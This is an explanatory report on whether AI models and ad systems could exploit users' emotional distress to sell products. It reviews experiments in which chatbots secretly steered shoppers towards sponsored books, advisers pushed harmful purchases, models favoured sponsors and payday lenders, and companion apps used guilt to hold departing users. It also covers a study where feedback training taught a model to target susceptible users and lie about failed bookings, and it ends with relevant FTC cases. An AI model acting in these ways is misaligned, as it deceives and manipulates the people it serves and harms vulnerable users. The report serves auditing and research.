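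Distress may not be the most useful emotion to a seller. Kranzbühler, Zerres and colleagues (2019) combined 1,035 effect sizes from research on encounters between firms and customers, covering ten emotions and 40,777 people. Gratitude had the largest effect, and positive emotions generally had stronger effects than negative ones. An assistant that comforts someone and then recommends a product might profit more from the user's gratitude than from their earlier sadness. That is a guess, but an auditor could test it by placing the product question before the comfort in some conversations and after it in others.

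### What neuromarketing measures

Neuromarketing uses brain and body measurements to study how people respond to products and advertisements. Its four common methods measure quite different things.

| Method | What it records | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) | Changes in blood oxygen that follow brain activity, located to within millimetres | The signal lags by several seconds, and the person lies still in a scanner |
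| Electroencephalography (EEG) | Voltage at the scalp, thousandths of a second apart | It locates activity poorly, especially deep in the brain |
| Skin conductance | Tiny changes in sweat, a sign of arousal | Delight and alarm look alike |
| Facial coding | Movements of the face, which software sorts into emotions | Expressions match feelings loosely |

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett et al., 2019), a review of the research, found that angry people scowl only about 30% of the time. People also scowl for other reasons, such as concentration.

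A text-based assistant has none of these instruments, but it hardly needs them. A user who types "I feel so anxious that I can't sleep" has named the emotion and one of its effects, which is more information than a sweat sensor can provide.

### Forecasting what people will choose

The best-known neuromarketing experiment is *Neural Predictors of Purchases* (2007), by Knutson and colleagues. They gave 26 adults money to spend and scanned their brains with fMRI as they shopped. On each trial, a person saw a product for a few seconds, then its price, and then chose whether to buy it. Activity in the nucleus accumbens, a brain region that responds to expected rewards, rose with how much people liked the product. When the price was too high, activity rose in the insula, a region often linked to unpleasant feelings, and fell in part of the prefrontal cortex.

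These brain signals came before the decision and predicted it correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People's ratings of how much they liked the product already predicted their decisions well, and adding the brain data improved the predictions only slightly.

Berns and Moore's *A Neural Predictor of Cultural Popularity* (2012) made a stronger case for scanning. A few years earlier, 27 adolescents had listened in a scanner to 15-second clips of songs by little-known artists and rated them. The researchers had not planned to forecast sales, but after one of the songs became a hit, they compared the scans and ratings with about three years of sales figures. Activity in the nucleus accumbens modestly predicted which songs sold, but the teenagers' ratings did not.

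A later experiment, *When Brain Beats Behavior* (2017), was designed from the start to make such a forecast. Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson scanned 30 people as they decided whether to give money to real projects on a crowdfunding website. Activity in the nucleus accumbens predicted which projects would reach their funding goals weeks later, while the participants' own choices did not. A second study found the same pattern. One explanation is that people share an initial enthusiasm for a project but differ in the reasons that follow, such as a tight budget or a dislike of documentaries.

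*Predicting Advertising Success Beyond Traditional Measures* (Venkatraman et al., 2015) compared methods including eye tracking, EEG, skin conductance, heart rate and fMRI on the same television commercials. It measured each ad's success by how much sales responded to it. Only fMRI clearly improved on ordinary survey questions in predicting that success. fMRI is also the most expensive of these methods and the hardest to use outside a hospital or university.

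### Why this is not a method for timing ads

Much of what vendors promise depends on reverse inference, which means reading a mental state off a pattern of brain activity. Suppose that love activates the insula. It doesn't follow that someone with an active insula is in love, because many other states activate it too. The psychologist Russell Poldrack set out the problem in 2006 as a matter of conditional probability:

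P(state | activity) = P(activity | state) × P(state) ÷ P(activity)

Suppose, using invented figures, that people feel love in one moment out of ten, and that the insula is active in 80% of those moments and 33% of all others. In 100 moments, the insula would be active in about 8 of the 10 loving moments and about 30 of the other 90. A person with an active insula would then be feeling love about one time in five.

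In 2011 the marketing consultant Martin Lindstrom wrote in *The New York Times* that people literally love their iPhones, citing insula activity in 16 volunteers. Poldrack and dozens of other neuroscientists replied that the insula is active in up to a third of all brain imaging studies.

The forecasting studies avoid this error because they correlate brain activity with sales and don't need to name the feeling involved. But each study used only about 30 people and a few dozen songs or projects. Small studies that reach statistical significance tend to overstate effects, and a researcher who can choose among many brain regions and time windows has many chances to find one that happens to match sales. Commercial firms seldom publish the data or formulas behind their scores, so outsiders can't tell how good a vendor's "engagement index" is.

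This work supports the claim that early emotional responses help forecast what people choose, sometimes better than their stated opinions. None of the experiments made people distressed, tried to sell to them at that moment and compared the result with selling to them when they were calmer, so they provide no evidence that firms know how to time ads to a person's distress. The mood experiments come closer to this test than any of the scanner experiments, but they used no personal targeting.

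### The Facebook document

The most cited example of a company apparently offering such timing is the leaked Facebook document of 2017. On 1 May that year, the newspaper *The Australian* reported that two Facebook executives in Australia had prepared the 23-page document for one of the country's big banks. The document reportedly described how Facebook could work out from posts, photos and interactions when young people felt "stressed", "defeated", "anxious" or like a "failure", and when they might need a "confidence boost". The data covered 6.4 million school pupils, students and young workers in Australia and New Zealand.

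In its first reply to the newspaper, Facebook apologized and promised to investigate a failure of process. But its public statement called the article misleading and said that the company "does not offer tools to target people based on their emotional state". It described the work as an analysis of how people express themselves, and said that the data were anonymous and aggregated and that nobody had used them to target ads. It added that the research had not gone through the company's usual review.

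Sarah Wynn-Williams, a director of global public policy at Facebook until 2017, contradicted this under oath. On 9 April 2025 she told a US Senate subcommittee that the company could identify when teenagers aged 13 to 17 felt worthless or helpless, and that it shared this with advertisers. She said that if a girl deleted a selfie, advertisers might take it as a good moment to sell her a beauty product. Meta, Facebook's parent company, called her testimony "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims".

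The two accounts conflict on whether anyone used the information to place ads, and the public record does not show which is correct. The document is decent evidence that staff thought emotional timing would appeal to a large advertiser. But it contains no published experiment, so even if Wynn-Williams is right, nobody outside the company knows whether a girl who had deleted a selfie was any more likely to buy the product.

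### Targeting by personality

Advertising targeted by personality, at least, has been tested in the field. *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz and colleagues, 2017) reports three Facebook advertising campaigns that reached more than 3.5 million people. The researchers could not target personality directly, so they targeted people who had "liked" pages that earlier research had linked to a trait.

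The largest campaign was for a British beauty retailer and reached about 3.1 million women. One ad, for extraverts, showed a woman dancing in a crowd, and the other, for introverts, showed a woman alone at a mirror. The researchers showed each ad to both audiences. Women who saw the ad that matched their presumed personality had about 50% higher odds of buying than women who saw the other. The other campaigns promoted a crossword app, with messages for people high or low in openness to experience, and a simple puzzle game, with a message for introverts.

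The percentages sound dramatic, but the ads persuaded very few people to buy. The beauty campaign led to 390 purchases, or about one for every 8,000 women reached. A 50% increase in purchases is still worth having for a retailer that pays little for each view.

In a reply published in 2018, Eckles, Gordon and Johnson questioned whether matching had caused even that difference. Facebook's software shows each ad to the members of the chosen audience who seem most likely to respond, rather than to a random sample. The dancing ad might therefore have reached extraverts who were more in the mood to shop than those who saw the mirror ad. A difference in sales would then reflect who saw each ad as well as what it said.

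Matz and colleagues replied that skewed ad delivery was very unlikely to explain their results, because each ad did better with its intended audience, and the software would have had to skew delivery in opposite directions to produce that pattern. Their reply weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, since software that learns who responds to which ad could skew delivery in this way. Only randomly assigning people to ads would settle the question, and outside researchers couldn't do that with Facebook's ordinary ad tools at the time.

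It is even harder to generalize from this study to assistants. Extraversion is a stable trait, whereas distress is a passing state. Experiments with chatbots address more directly whether a conversational system can influence purchases at all.

### What an audit should test first

An auditor with a limited budget has to weigh the strength of the evidence against the harm a sale could do. On that basis, four pairings of emotional state and product deserve to be tested first.

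| Disclosure | Product | Reason to test it | Evidence that buying rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness after a loss | Cheap, useful goods | It is closest to the experiments on sadness and prices | Small experiments, one replication |
| Sadness with a shortage of money | Personal loans, buy-now-pay-later | Sad people accept less in order to be paid now, and a bad loan can do lasting damage | Indirect |
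| Anxiety or poor sleep | Supplements, relaxation apps, insurance | The product claims to treat the worry | Mostly surveys |
| Shame about one's appearance | Beauty and weight-loss products | Wynn-Williams's testimony describes this case | No public test |

The best first test would pair sadness with a loan, since OpenAI's policy could allow a loan ad after a passing remark about a bad month. Happiness and disgust make useful comparisons, because an ad that appears after any strong feeling is probably a response to emotional talk in general. It would be much harder to explain by chance matching if the ad appeared only after sadness.

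The pooled effect on buying (d = 0.43) is probably too high for real advertising. When the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies in 2015, the effects were about half as large on average. Halving 0.43 gives roughly 0.2, and the real effect may be smaller still because ads compete with distractions that a laboratory keeps out. A reasonable range for the average user is therefore between zero and 0.2, though spending could well fall for luxuries and among people who have lost income.

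We can estimate sales from these figures if we assume that 5% of calm people who click an ad go on to buy, that willingness to pay follows a bell curve, and that sadness shifts the whole curve upwards. For the bids, we again assume that the advertiser would pay up to $40 for a sale.

| Shift (d) | Buyers per 100 clicks | Natural bid per click |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | $2.00 |
| 0.1 | 6.1 | $2.45 |
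| 0.2 | 7.4 | $2.97 |
| 0.43 | 11.2 | $4.49 |

At a shift of 0.2, two or three more people in every hundred would buy. Few shoppers or shopkeepers would notice, but the change could have a large effect on which ads sad people are shown. If the ads are equally relevant and a rival bids $2.50, the advertiser loses every auction for calm users and wins every auction for sad ones, provided that the system has learned the difference in buying.

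## Can a chatbot steer purchases without people noticing?

An assistant can influence a sale through its advice as well as through the ads beside it, and several recent experiments have measured how strongly. When researchers instructed leading models to promote certain products, most people chose a promoted product, and few could tell which products the model had promoted. These experiments are good evidence that chatbots can steer purchases. They did not compare distressed shoppers with calm ones, so they don't show whether steering works better on people who are upset.

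### A bookshop with hidden sponsors

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran the most realistic test, reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books and asked each to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles, to receive after the study. Software randomly marked one in five of the displayed books as sponsored, so sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the rest, and someone choosing blindly would pick one about 20% of the time.

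Each participant shopped under one of five conditions:

- **Search placement.** An ordinary search page listed the sponsored books first, without a label.
- **Chat placement.** A chatbot showed the sponsored book first in each set of recommendations but described every book neutrally.
- **Active persuasion.** The layout was the same, but the researchers instructed the model to persuade people to choose sponsored books.
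- **Persuasion with a label.** The researchers also warned people that the chatbot would promote some books, and put the word "Sponsored" beside them.
- **Concealed persuasion.** The researchers instructed the model to persuade people without letting them notice.

In the four chat conditions, each person chatted with one of five models, chosen at random. Three were American (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro) and two were Chinese (Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2).

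| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points (not significant) |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Active persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Persuasion with a label | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

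Replacing the search page with a chatbot did not significantly change the share of people who chose a sponsored book. That share more than doubled when the chatbot was instructed to persuade, and the five models did not differ significantly. The effect therefore came mainly from the instruction, which was a few lines in the hidden system prompt.

The label and warning together lowered the share by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The figures are compatible with no effect or with a cut of about 12 points. The labelled condition ran a few weeks after the unlabelled one, so the comparison is slightly less reliable. Even a 12-point cut would have left sponsored books far more popular than under neutral placement.

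OpenAI's Sponsored Agents resemble the labelled condition because users know a business is paying. However, people reach a Sponsored Agent by clicking an ad and probably expect a sales pitch, whereas the chatbot in the experiment looked like a guide to the whole catalogue.

### What people noticed, and what they kept

The researchers measured detection by asking people whether the system had favoured any books and, if so, which. Detection accuracy is the share of the named books that were sponsored, and anyone who had noticed nothing scored zero. Most of the low scores came from people who had noticed nothing. Under active persuasion, only 22.3% reported any bias, but those who did were correct on 80% of the books they named. User complaints would therefore reveal only a small part of such steering, though they might be fairly reliable.

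Participants then chose between keeping their book and taking $1 in cash. The share who kept the book ranged from 30.3% to 38.7% across conditions, with no significant difference between them. Salvi and colleagues infer that the chatbot had convinced people, because those who had merely gone along with it would have taken the money more often.

That reading is plausible, but the test is weak. Roughly two-thirds of participants gave up their book for a dollar, although the average price in the catalogue was $7.40, so most of them can't have cared much about their choice. With about 400 people in each condition, the study could also have missed a difference of several points. People who spend their own money on something expensive may be harder to steer.

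Finally, the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and let people change their minds. In each persuasion condition, the share who kept the book fell by about five percentage points. It fell just as much among people who had seen the labels all along, which suggests that they knew a book was sponsored but hadn't realized how hard the chatbot was pushing it.

### How the models did it

In the transcripts, the models steered people largely by making unsponsored books less appealing. Under active persuasion they praised nearly every sponsored book, but the amount of praise did not predict what people chose. The best predictors were warnings and caveats about unsponsored books, followed by flat descriptions that gave no reason to read those books. Linking a sponsored book to the person's tastes also helped. Provably false claims were rare. The models chose these tactics in response to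 each conversation, so the associations may not be causal. Still, an auditor who read only the sentences about the promoted product could miss much of the steering.

Poor answers would not alert people to the steering either. For *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that weaves personalised ads into its replies. Instructing models to serve ads lowered their scores on certain standard tests by only about 2%.

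The bookshop study did not vary anyone's emotional state. The personalisation it recorded drew on reading habits and tastes. A model could connect a product to a recent bereavement in much the same way, but a separate study would need to test that.

### Advisers with a hidden objective

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI adviser could move people towards products that were plainly bad for them. Some of their 233 participants discussed personal dilemmas, and the others discussed hypothetical purchases, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medication. Each purchase had four options: a product that suited the stated needs and budget, a probable scam, an over-budget product with unnecessary features, and a cheap product whose subscription fees eventually exceeded the budget.

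The advisers all ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. A neutral adviser tried to help. A manipulative one had a secret scoring system that gave 100 points for steering the person to a particular bad option, 50 for any other bad option and none for the good one. A second manipulative adviser had the same scoring system and a list of established psychological tactics.

After a conversation of at least ten turns, people talking to the manipulative adviser moved towards a harmful product in 61.4% of cases, compared with 28.3% for the neutral adviser. The paper's abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%, which is still a large gap. Giving the manipulative adviser a list of tactics made no difference to how often people moved (59.6%). A seller would therefore only need to give the model a goal, and an auditor searching the system prompt for manipulative techniques might find none.

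About 87% of people who discussed purchases with the manipulative adviser found it helpful, and only 13% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, though nobody had asked them about one. People with lower self-esteem were somewhat more likely to move towards a harmful purchase, but self-esteem is a fairly stable trait rather than a passing emotional state. The researchers had also screened out people with mental or physical health conditions to protect them, which was ethically right but removed many of the people whom emotional targeting would affect most.

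### Does more manipulation sell more?

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) found no simple relationship between how manipulative a chatbot's wording is and how effective it is, so auditors cannot estimate harm simply by counting manipulative phrases. The Google DeepMind team ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, who discussed public policy, investments or food supplements with Gemini 3 Pro.

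One version of the model was told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt and false urgency. Another had only a hidden goal and an instruction not to deceive. A comparison group read one-sided information cards instead. In the policy conversations, where the researchers counted tactics, at least one appeared in 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate and in 8.8% from the other version. Yet the two versions changed people's policy views and actions about equally.

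Both versions made people more willing than the cards did to stake a small bonus on their chosen investments, but the share who gave up part of a bonus for a supplement trial did not differ significantly between the groups. A result for loans may therefore not apply to sleeping pills, and auditors would need to test each kind of product separately.

In the policy conversations, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in the direction the model was pushing, while casting doubt on the person's surroundings was associated with more. A model may use guilt when someone is already resisting, so these correlations don't prove that guilt backfires. They do suggest that auditors should record how a system treats people separately from whether that treatment changes what they do, since a sales pitch that relies on guilt may be objectionable even if it sells nothing.

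### Will models favour a sponsor over the user?

The experiments described so far gave models firm instructions, but in *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the system prompt only encouraged a flight-booking assistant to favour some airlines and left the choice to the model. The researchers wrote the customers' messages, so the study tested models rather than human shoppers. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended a sponsored flight in more than half of their trials, even though it cost almost twice as much as the alternative. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%.

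In another test, the customer had already asked to book with a particular unsponsored airline. Every model brought up a sponsored alternative at least sometimes, and on average, 65% of those responses did not disclose the sponsorship.

The models also recommended the expensive flight more often to customers who seemed well-off (64.1% of the time) than to those who seemed poorer (48.6%). On average, this protected the people who could least afford the fare. It also shows that a model can change how it sells based on what it infers about the user, an ability that persuasion targeting emotions requires.

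In the most worrying test, a user in serious financial trouble asked for advice, and the system prompt told the model to promote payday lenders where this was necessary for the user's benefit. Nine of the ten models tested recommended the lenders at least 60% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never did, so the instruction did not make the recommendation inevitable. Because the test included no matched users without financial trouble, we can't tell whether hardship made the models more likely to promote the lenders.

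Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated these tests on ten models that anyone can download and two from OpenAI. The OpenAI models promoted a payday lender in all 200 trials, and the others did so in 958 of 1,000. The scoring relied on keywords, so a reply that warned against payday loans would also have counted as promotion. A manual check of 30 replies suggested that this was rare, but a sample that small can't rule out an error rate of several per cent.

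They also tried four short additions to the user's flight request. The most effective was an instruction to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one.

| Addition to the user's request | Sponsored picks, ten downloadable models | Sponsored picks, two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
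| Ignore instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest acceptable flight | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| Make a neutral table, then pick the cheapest | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The title overstates the table's role. Asking for the cheapest acceptable flight removed most of the bias without a table, and the researchers did not test a table alone. Maier and colleagues argue that such requests would not protect someone in financial distress from a payday loan, because that person is in no position to compare offers. They did not test this, but it seems reasonable, since a person who asks for help in a crisis may not know there are other offers to compare.

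In the replication, three AI graders read the same 1,000 flight replies and put the rate of sponsored recommendations at 47%, 65% and 71%. An auditor who reports a rate should therefore explain how the replies were graded and check a sample by hand. Comparisons between conditions are more reliable, as long as the same grader scores both.

### Emotional appeals timed to a goodbye

Companion apps, which offer users an artificial friend or partner, provide the clearest evidence of chatbots making emotional appeals at a particular moment. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play a user on six such apps. In each of 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o said goodbye after four exchanges, and the researchers recorded the app's reply.

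On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies used an emotional tactic to delay the user's departure. Some suggested that the user was leaving too soon or would hurt the companion by going. Others hinted at something the user would miss, such as a selfie. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, focuses on wellbeing and operates as a public benefit corporation. It produced no such replies, which shows that a friendly chatbot doesn't have to behave this way.

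The researchers then tested whether the tactics work on people. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. Those who received a polite farewell sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed for another 16 seconds. Those who were told "before you go, I want to say one more thing" sent 3.6 more and stayed for another 98 seconds. A needy reply, "I exist solely for you, remember?", had a smaller effect, with an average of 0.93 more messages.

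People kept talking after the hint because they were curious, and anger explained some of the extra messages after the other replies. Guilt did not explain the effect, and people who stayed did not report enjoying it. In a sample of those who kept writing, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving.

These apps were trying to hold users' attention, which can bring in money through ads and subscriptions, but the study did not measure sales. They were also responding to users who said goodbye, rather than to users who disclosed distress. Still, recognising that someone is about to leave is similar, for a language model, to recognising that someone is lonely. The audit could not show whether the developers had asked for this behaviour or the models had picked it up in training.

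### How targeting could arise without an order

Training could produce emotional targeting even if nobody asked for it. The best evidence comes from *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model its makers had already trained to behave safely, talk to simulated users. Another model supplied the users' thumbs up or down. The researchers trained the chatbot towards replies users liked and away from those they disliked, then repeated the cycle several times.

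In one scenario, users confided a temptation, such as taking drugs, to a chatbot acting as a therapist. Most users rewarded sensible advice, but some rewarded encouragement to give in. Even when only 2% of users were in this susceptible group, the model learned to recognise them from their background details and encourage them, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. It learned this without being told to look for susceptible people, because treating them differently earned more approval.

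Williams and colleagues did not test advertising or sales, so extending their result to clicks and purchases is an inference. The reasoning is simple, though. A system that earns a reward for each sale tries to maximise

expected sales = sum over groups of (group's share of users × chance of a sale with the pitch that group receives)

If the system can tell the groups apart, it can choose the best pitch for each one. A group's size affects how quickly the system learns, but not which pitch sells best to that group.

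Suppose 2% of users are distressed, and a sales agent can use either a plain pitch or a high-pressure one. In this invented example, pressure puts calm users off but works on distressed ones.

| Approach | Calm users who buy | Distressed users who buy | Sales per 100 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pitch for everyone | 5% | 5% | 5.00 |
| Pressing pitch for everyone | 3% | 12% | 3.18 |
| Pressing pitch for distressed users only | 5% | 12% | 5.14 |

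Pressing everyone would reduce the seller's sales by more than a third, so a company that tested the tactic on all its users would drop it, but a system that adapts to each conversation would keep using it on distressed people. Total sales would rise by less than 3%, which managers could easily mistake for a routine improvement. By a standard statistical calculation, the system would need to try each of the two pitches on about 250 distressed people to reliably distinguish a 12% success rate from a 5% one. If 2% of users are distressed, that would take about 25,000 conversations, a tiny number for an assistant with a billion users.

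The same reasoning applies to a system that only chooses among finished ads, except that it would learn which message to show rather than what to say. Clicks could be a riskier target than sales, because clicking is free and an alarming headline can attract clicks without selling anything.

For emotionally targeted selling to happen in a real product, the system must have access to signs of distress, try different messages and learn from the results. OpenAI's ad system already chooses among messages and learns from purchases, but it is not publicly known whether it uses signs of distress. Distressed people must also respond to the messages differently from calm people, and the evidence that they do is weak.

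If distressed people buy less, return more purchases or abandon an app that pressures them, optimisation could also teach a system to leave them alone, provided it takes account of those outcomes. In a further experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, needy and coercive farewells made people more inclined to quit the app and criticise it to others. A system that counts only today's clicks or sales would not learn from that reaction. What a system is rewarded for, and over how long, could therefore matter more than any instruction about emotions.

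Williams and colleagues also found that the behaviour was hard to remove. Adding conventional safety training did little. In a ticket-booking scenario, the chatbot had learned to lie about failed bookings. When the researchers used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the chatbot stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking instead.

Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not reveal the targeting either. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would include only about 20 with such users, too few to noticeably change the average. To find this kind of targeting, an auditor has to create many conversations containing the relevant disclosures and analyse them separately.

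## What does United States consumer law forbid, and what did the FTC's cases turn on?

If an auditor found that an assistant pushed loans harder at distressed users, the auditor would still have to show that this broke a law. In the United States, the most likely one is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, enforces it. Section 5 has no rule about emotions or timing, so a case about them has to meet the general test for deception or the one for unfairness.

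### The test for deception

The FTC (1983) set out three elements of deception in a policy statement:

1. A company makes a statement, leaves something out or does something that is likely to mislead.
2. It is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances.
3. It is material, which means that it is likely to affect what people choose or do.

Because "likely" is enough, the FTC doesn't have to find anyone who fell for the claim.

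Suppose an assistant recommends a payday loan to the bereaved woman with a funeral to arrange, but suggests instalments to a calmer person with the same bill. If it tells her that the loan is her cheapest option, and it isn't, the first element is easy to prove. If everything it says about the loan is true, the case is much harder. She might object that nobody told her that her distress had prompted the recommendation. But an omission is deceptive only if it makes something else misleading, and the FTC notes that some omissions are lawful even when the missing information would have helped consumers. An auditor would therefore look for a statement that the omission makes misleading, such as "this is what I'd suggest to anyone in your position".

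The second element is more favourable to her. When a company aims a practice at a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would react. One of its examples is the terminally ill, who may be especially susceptible to exaggerated claims of a cure. If a system singles out grieving people, the FTC could ask how a reasonable grieving person would understand the message. However, its examples (children, the elderly, the terminally ill and doctors) all have a lasting characteristic, and someone who is upset for one evening is less clearly part of such a group.

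The third element, materiality, is rarely hard to show for a loan, since the loan's cost is plainly material. The FTC also presumes that express claims are material. But it generally does not act against obvious exaggeration or honest opinion, so "you deserve it" in a holiday ad would probably be lawful.

The FTC is also cautious about bringing deception cases over products that are cheap, easy to judge and often bought, because their sellers depend on repeat customers. The laboratory evidence that sadness makes people willing to pay more comes from experiments with highlighter pens and water bottles. Even if the effect were large in real shops, the agency would have more reason to pursue cases over loans or sleep supplements.

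### The test for unfairness

A practice can be unfair even if everything the seller says is true. Under the FTC's (1980) policy statement to the Senate, an unfair practice must cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Congress wrote this test into the FTC Act in 1994. The FTC had used its unfairness power so freely in the 1970s that Congress objected, and in the 1990s the agency almost stopped using that power.

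A substantial injury usually means lost money or a risk to health. Emotional impact alone will not ordinarily make a practice unfair, so the woman could not complain merely that the ad felt intrusive. A small loss can count if many people suffer it. Suppose, with invented figures, that pressure raises the share of distressed users who take a loan from 5% to 12%, and that each loan costs $60 in fees. Every million distressed users who received the pitch would take 70,000 extra loans and pay $4.2 million in extra fees. The injury would be smaller, because some of the borrowers needed the money.

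The second requirement is the hardest to meet. People can ignore a labelled ad, and the FTC normally expects them to compare offers and reject bad ones. It steps in when a seller unreasonably creates or takes advantage of an obstacle to free choice. Grief could be such an obstacle, and on this wording the seller need not have caused it. The bookshop experiment suggests that a label doesn't make steering easy to avoid, though its participants weren't choosing loans.

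The FTC lists "undue influence over highly susceptible classes of purchasers" among unfair practices. In a footnote, it concedes that undue influence in advertising is difficult to define, and limits enforcement to "substantial coercive-like practices and significant consumer injury". One discreet loan ad under a condolence message would fall well short of that standard, but a sales agent that kept mentioning the funeral, invented a deadline and told the user not to trouble her family might meet it.

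On the third requirement, the company could argue that timely offers help people and that advertising pays for free access, but only the benefits that emotional targeting adds would count. The FTC also weighs the burdens a remedy would impose. For example, a filter strict enough to stop the loan ad might also remove the florist's ad, which the woman could use.

### Why a published promise helps

OpenAI's help page answers "No" to whether ads will appear in sensitive chats. If an auditor kept finding ads in such chats, that answer would be the misleading statement that a deception case needs. The answer is an express claim, so the FTC would presume that it matters to users. The FTC would not have to prove that a user bought anything or lost money.

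Showing that the promise was false also wouldn't require proof of emotional targeting. An ad system that ignored users' feelings could still make the promise false by placing an ad beneath a message about a bereavement. The easiest claim to bring therefore doesn't establish emotionally targeted persuasion, and an auditor who wins it should not report that it does.

OpenAI could point to its placement policy, which can allow ads after a passing reference to a hardship. That defence has limits because, according to the FTC, accurate information further down may not correct a false headline, and fine print may not fix a misleading claim. But few people would call a recipe request sensitive because it mentions a funeral. Test conversations for this purpose should therefore centre on something any reader would call sensitive, such as a recent death or a threatened eviction.

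OpenAI could also blame a stray ad on a filter error, so one ad would be weak evidence that the promise was false, but ads in a third of conversations about bereavement would be strong evidence. The auditor therefore needs to measure how often these ads appear, across enough conversations to rule out chance. The auditor also needs dated copies of the promise, because OpenAI revised its advertising rules several times in 2026 and each test has to be judged against the wording in force that day.

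Punishing companies for broken promises also gives them a reason to promise less. An operator that has said nothing about sensitive conversations can't break a promise about them. An unfairness claim is harder to prove, but it can still be brought against that operator.

### BetterHelp's promises about private answers

The FTC case closest to this situation involved BetterHelp, an online counselling service. New users filled in a questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether they had experienced depression or suicidal thoughts. At several points during sign-up, BetterHelp promised to use their health data only for limited purposes such as counselling. According to the FTC, the company then sent users' email addresses, IP addresses and questionnaire information to Facebook, Snapchat, Criteo and Pinterest for advertising. *FTC to Advertisers*, an analysis by the law firm Kelley Drye,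 adds that the information allegedly included users' answers to questions about their finances.

BetterHelp gave Facebook the email addresses of users, disclosed that they had been in therapy before, and told Facebook to find similar people and show them ads for counselling. The FTC said this helped bring in tens of thousands of paying users and millions of dollars.

The case depended on comparing what BetterHelp had told users with where their data went. BetterHelp's statements appeared on its own screens, where an outsider could have copied them. The FTC's complaint had eight counts, including failing to disclose the advertising use and unfairly failing to obtain consent. An omission can therefore support a charge when the data are sensitive enough, although BetterHelp had also made explicit promises.

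BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million for partial refunds, and the FTC finalized the order in July 2023. The order bans BetterHelp from sharing health data for advertising and requires it to tell recipients to delete the data they received. BetterHelp said the settlement was not an admission of wrongdoing (Fortune, 2023).

An assistant's operator could repeat this pattern without sharing data with anyone. It could promise not to use what users confided about their mental health for advertising, then use that information to choose ads itself. Outsiders would find this harder to detect because the data would never leave the company.

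### Credit Karma's experiments

Credit Karma, which shows people their credit scores and recommends financial products, told many users between 2018 and 2021 that they were "pre-approved" for credit cards. For many of these offers, lenders turned down almost a third of the people who applied. The FTC (2022) charged the company with deception, and Credit Karma agreed to pay $3 million to people who had wasted time applying.

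The denials showed that the claim was false. The more unusual evidence came from Credit Karma's own A/B tests, experiments in which a company shows different versions of a page to different users and counts the clicks. More people clicked when an offer said "pre-approved" than when it said they had "excellent" odds. The FTC used this to argue that Credit Karma knew the word conveyed a false certainty. The result is also good evidence of materiality, because the wording changed what people did. Credit Karma's training materials for customer service staff listed complaints from rejected "pre-approved" applicants as a common issue.

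For emotional selling, the equivalent would be an internal test that compared pitches among distressed and calm users. If the test showed that "don't face this alone" sold more loans to the bereaved, it would be better evidence of an effect than any laboratory study of sadness. An outside auditor can show that the wording differs between matched accounts, but can't measure its effect on sales because simulated users don't buy anything.

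The order requires Credit Karma to keep records of its A/B tests, surveys, and psychological or behavioural research. A company whose ad system learns from clicks may never write up a test in the form the order describes, but the system's logs of which message each group received and what happened next would contain much the same comparison.

### What Epic Games' staff and players reported

Epic Games, which makes the video game *Fortnite*, saved players' payment cards by default and let them buy virtual goods by pressing one button. On phones, the preview button was very close to the purchase button. The FTC alleged that the design led to millions of dollars in charges that people had not agreed to, many of them made by children. It also alleged that Epic locked the accounts of customers who disputed charges with their card companies.

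Epic had received more than a million complaints. Its staff had recommended a confirmation screen, which the company rejected partly because it might reduce "impulse purchases". A designer who had hidden the refund option reported that in the latest round of testing "not a single player found this option". When he asked whether to make the option easier to find, a superior told him it was perfect where it was.

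In March 2023 the FTC finalised an order requiring Epic to pay $245 million for refunds. The order bars Epic from using dark patterns to charge people and from locking them out for disputing a charge. A separate $275 million penalty concerned children's privacy.

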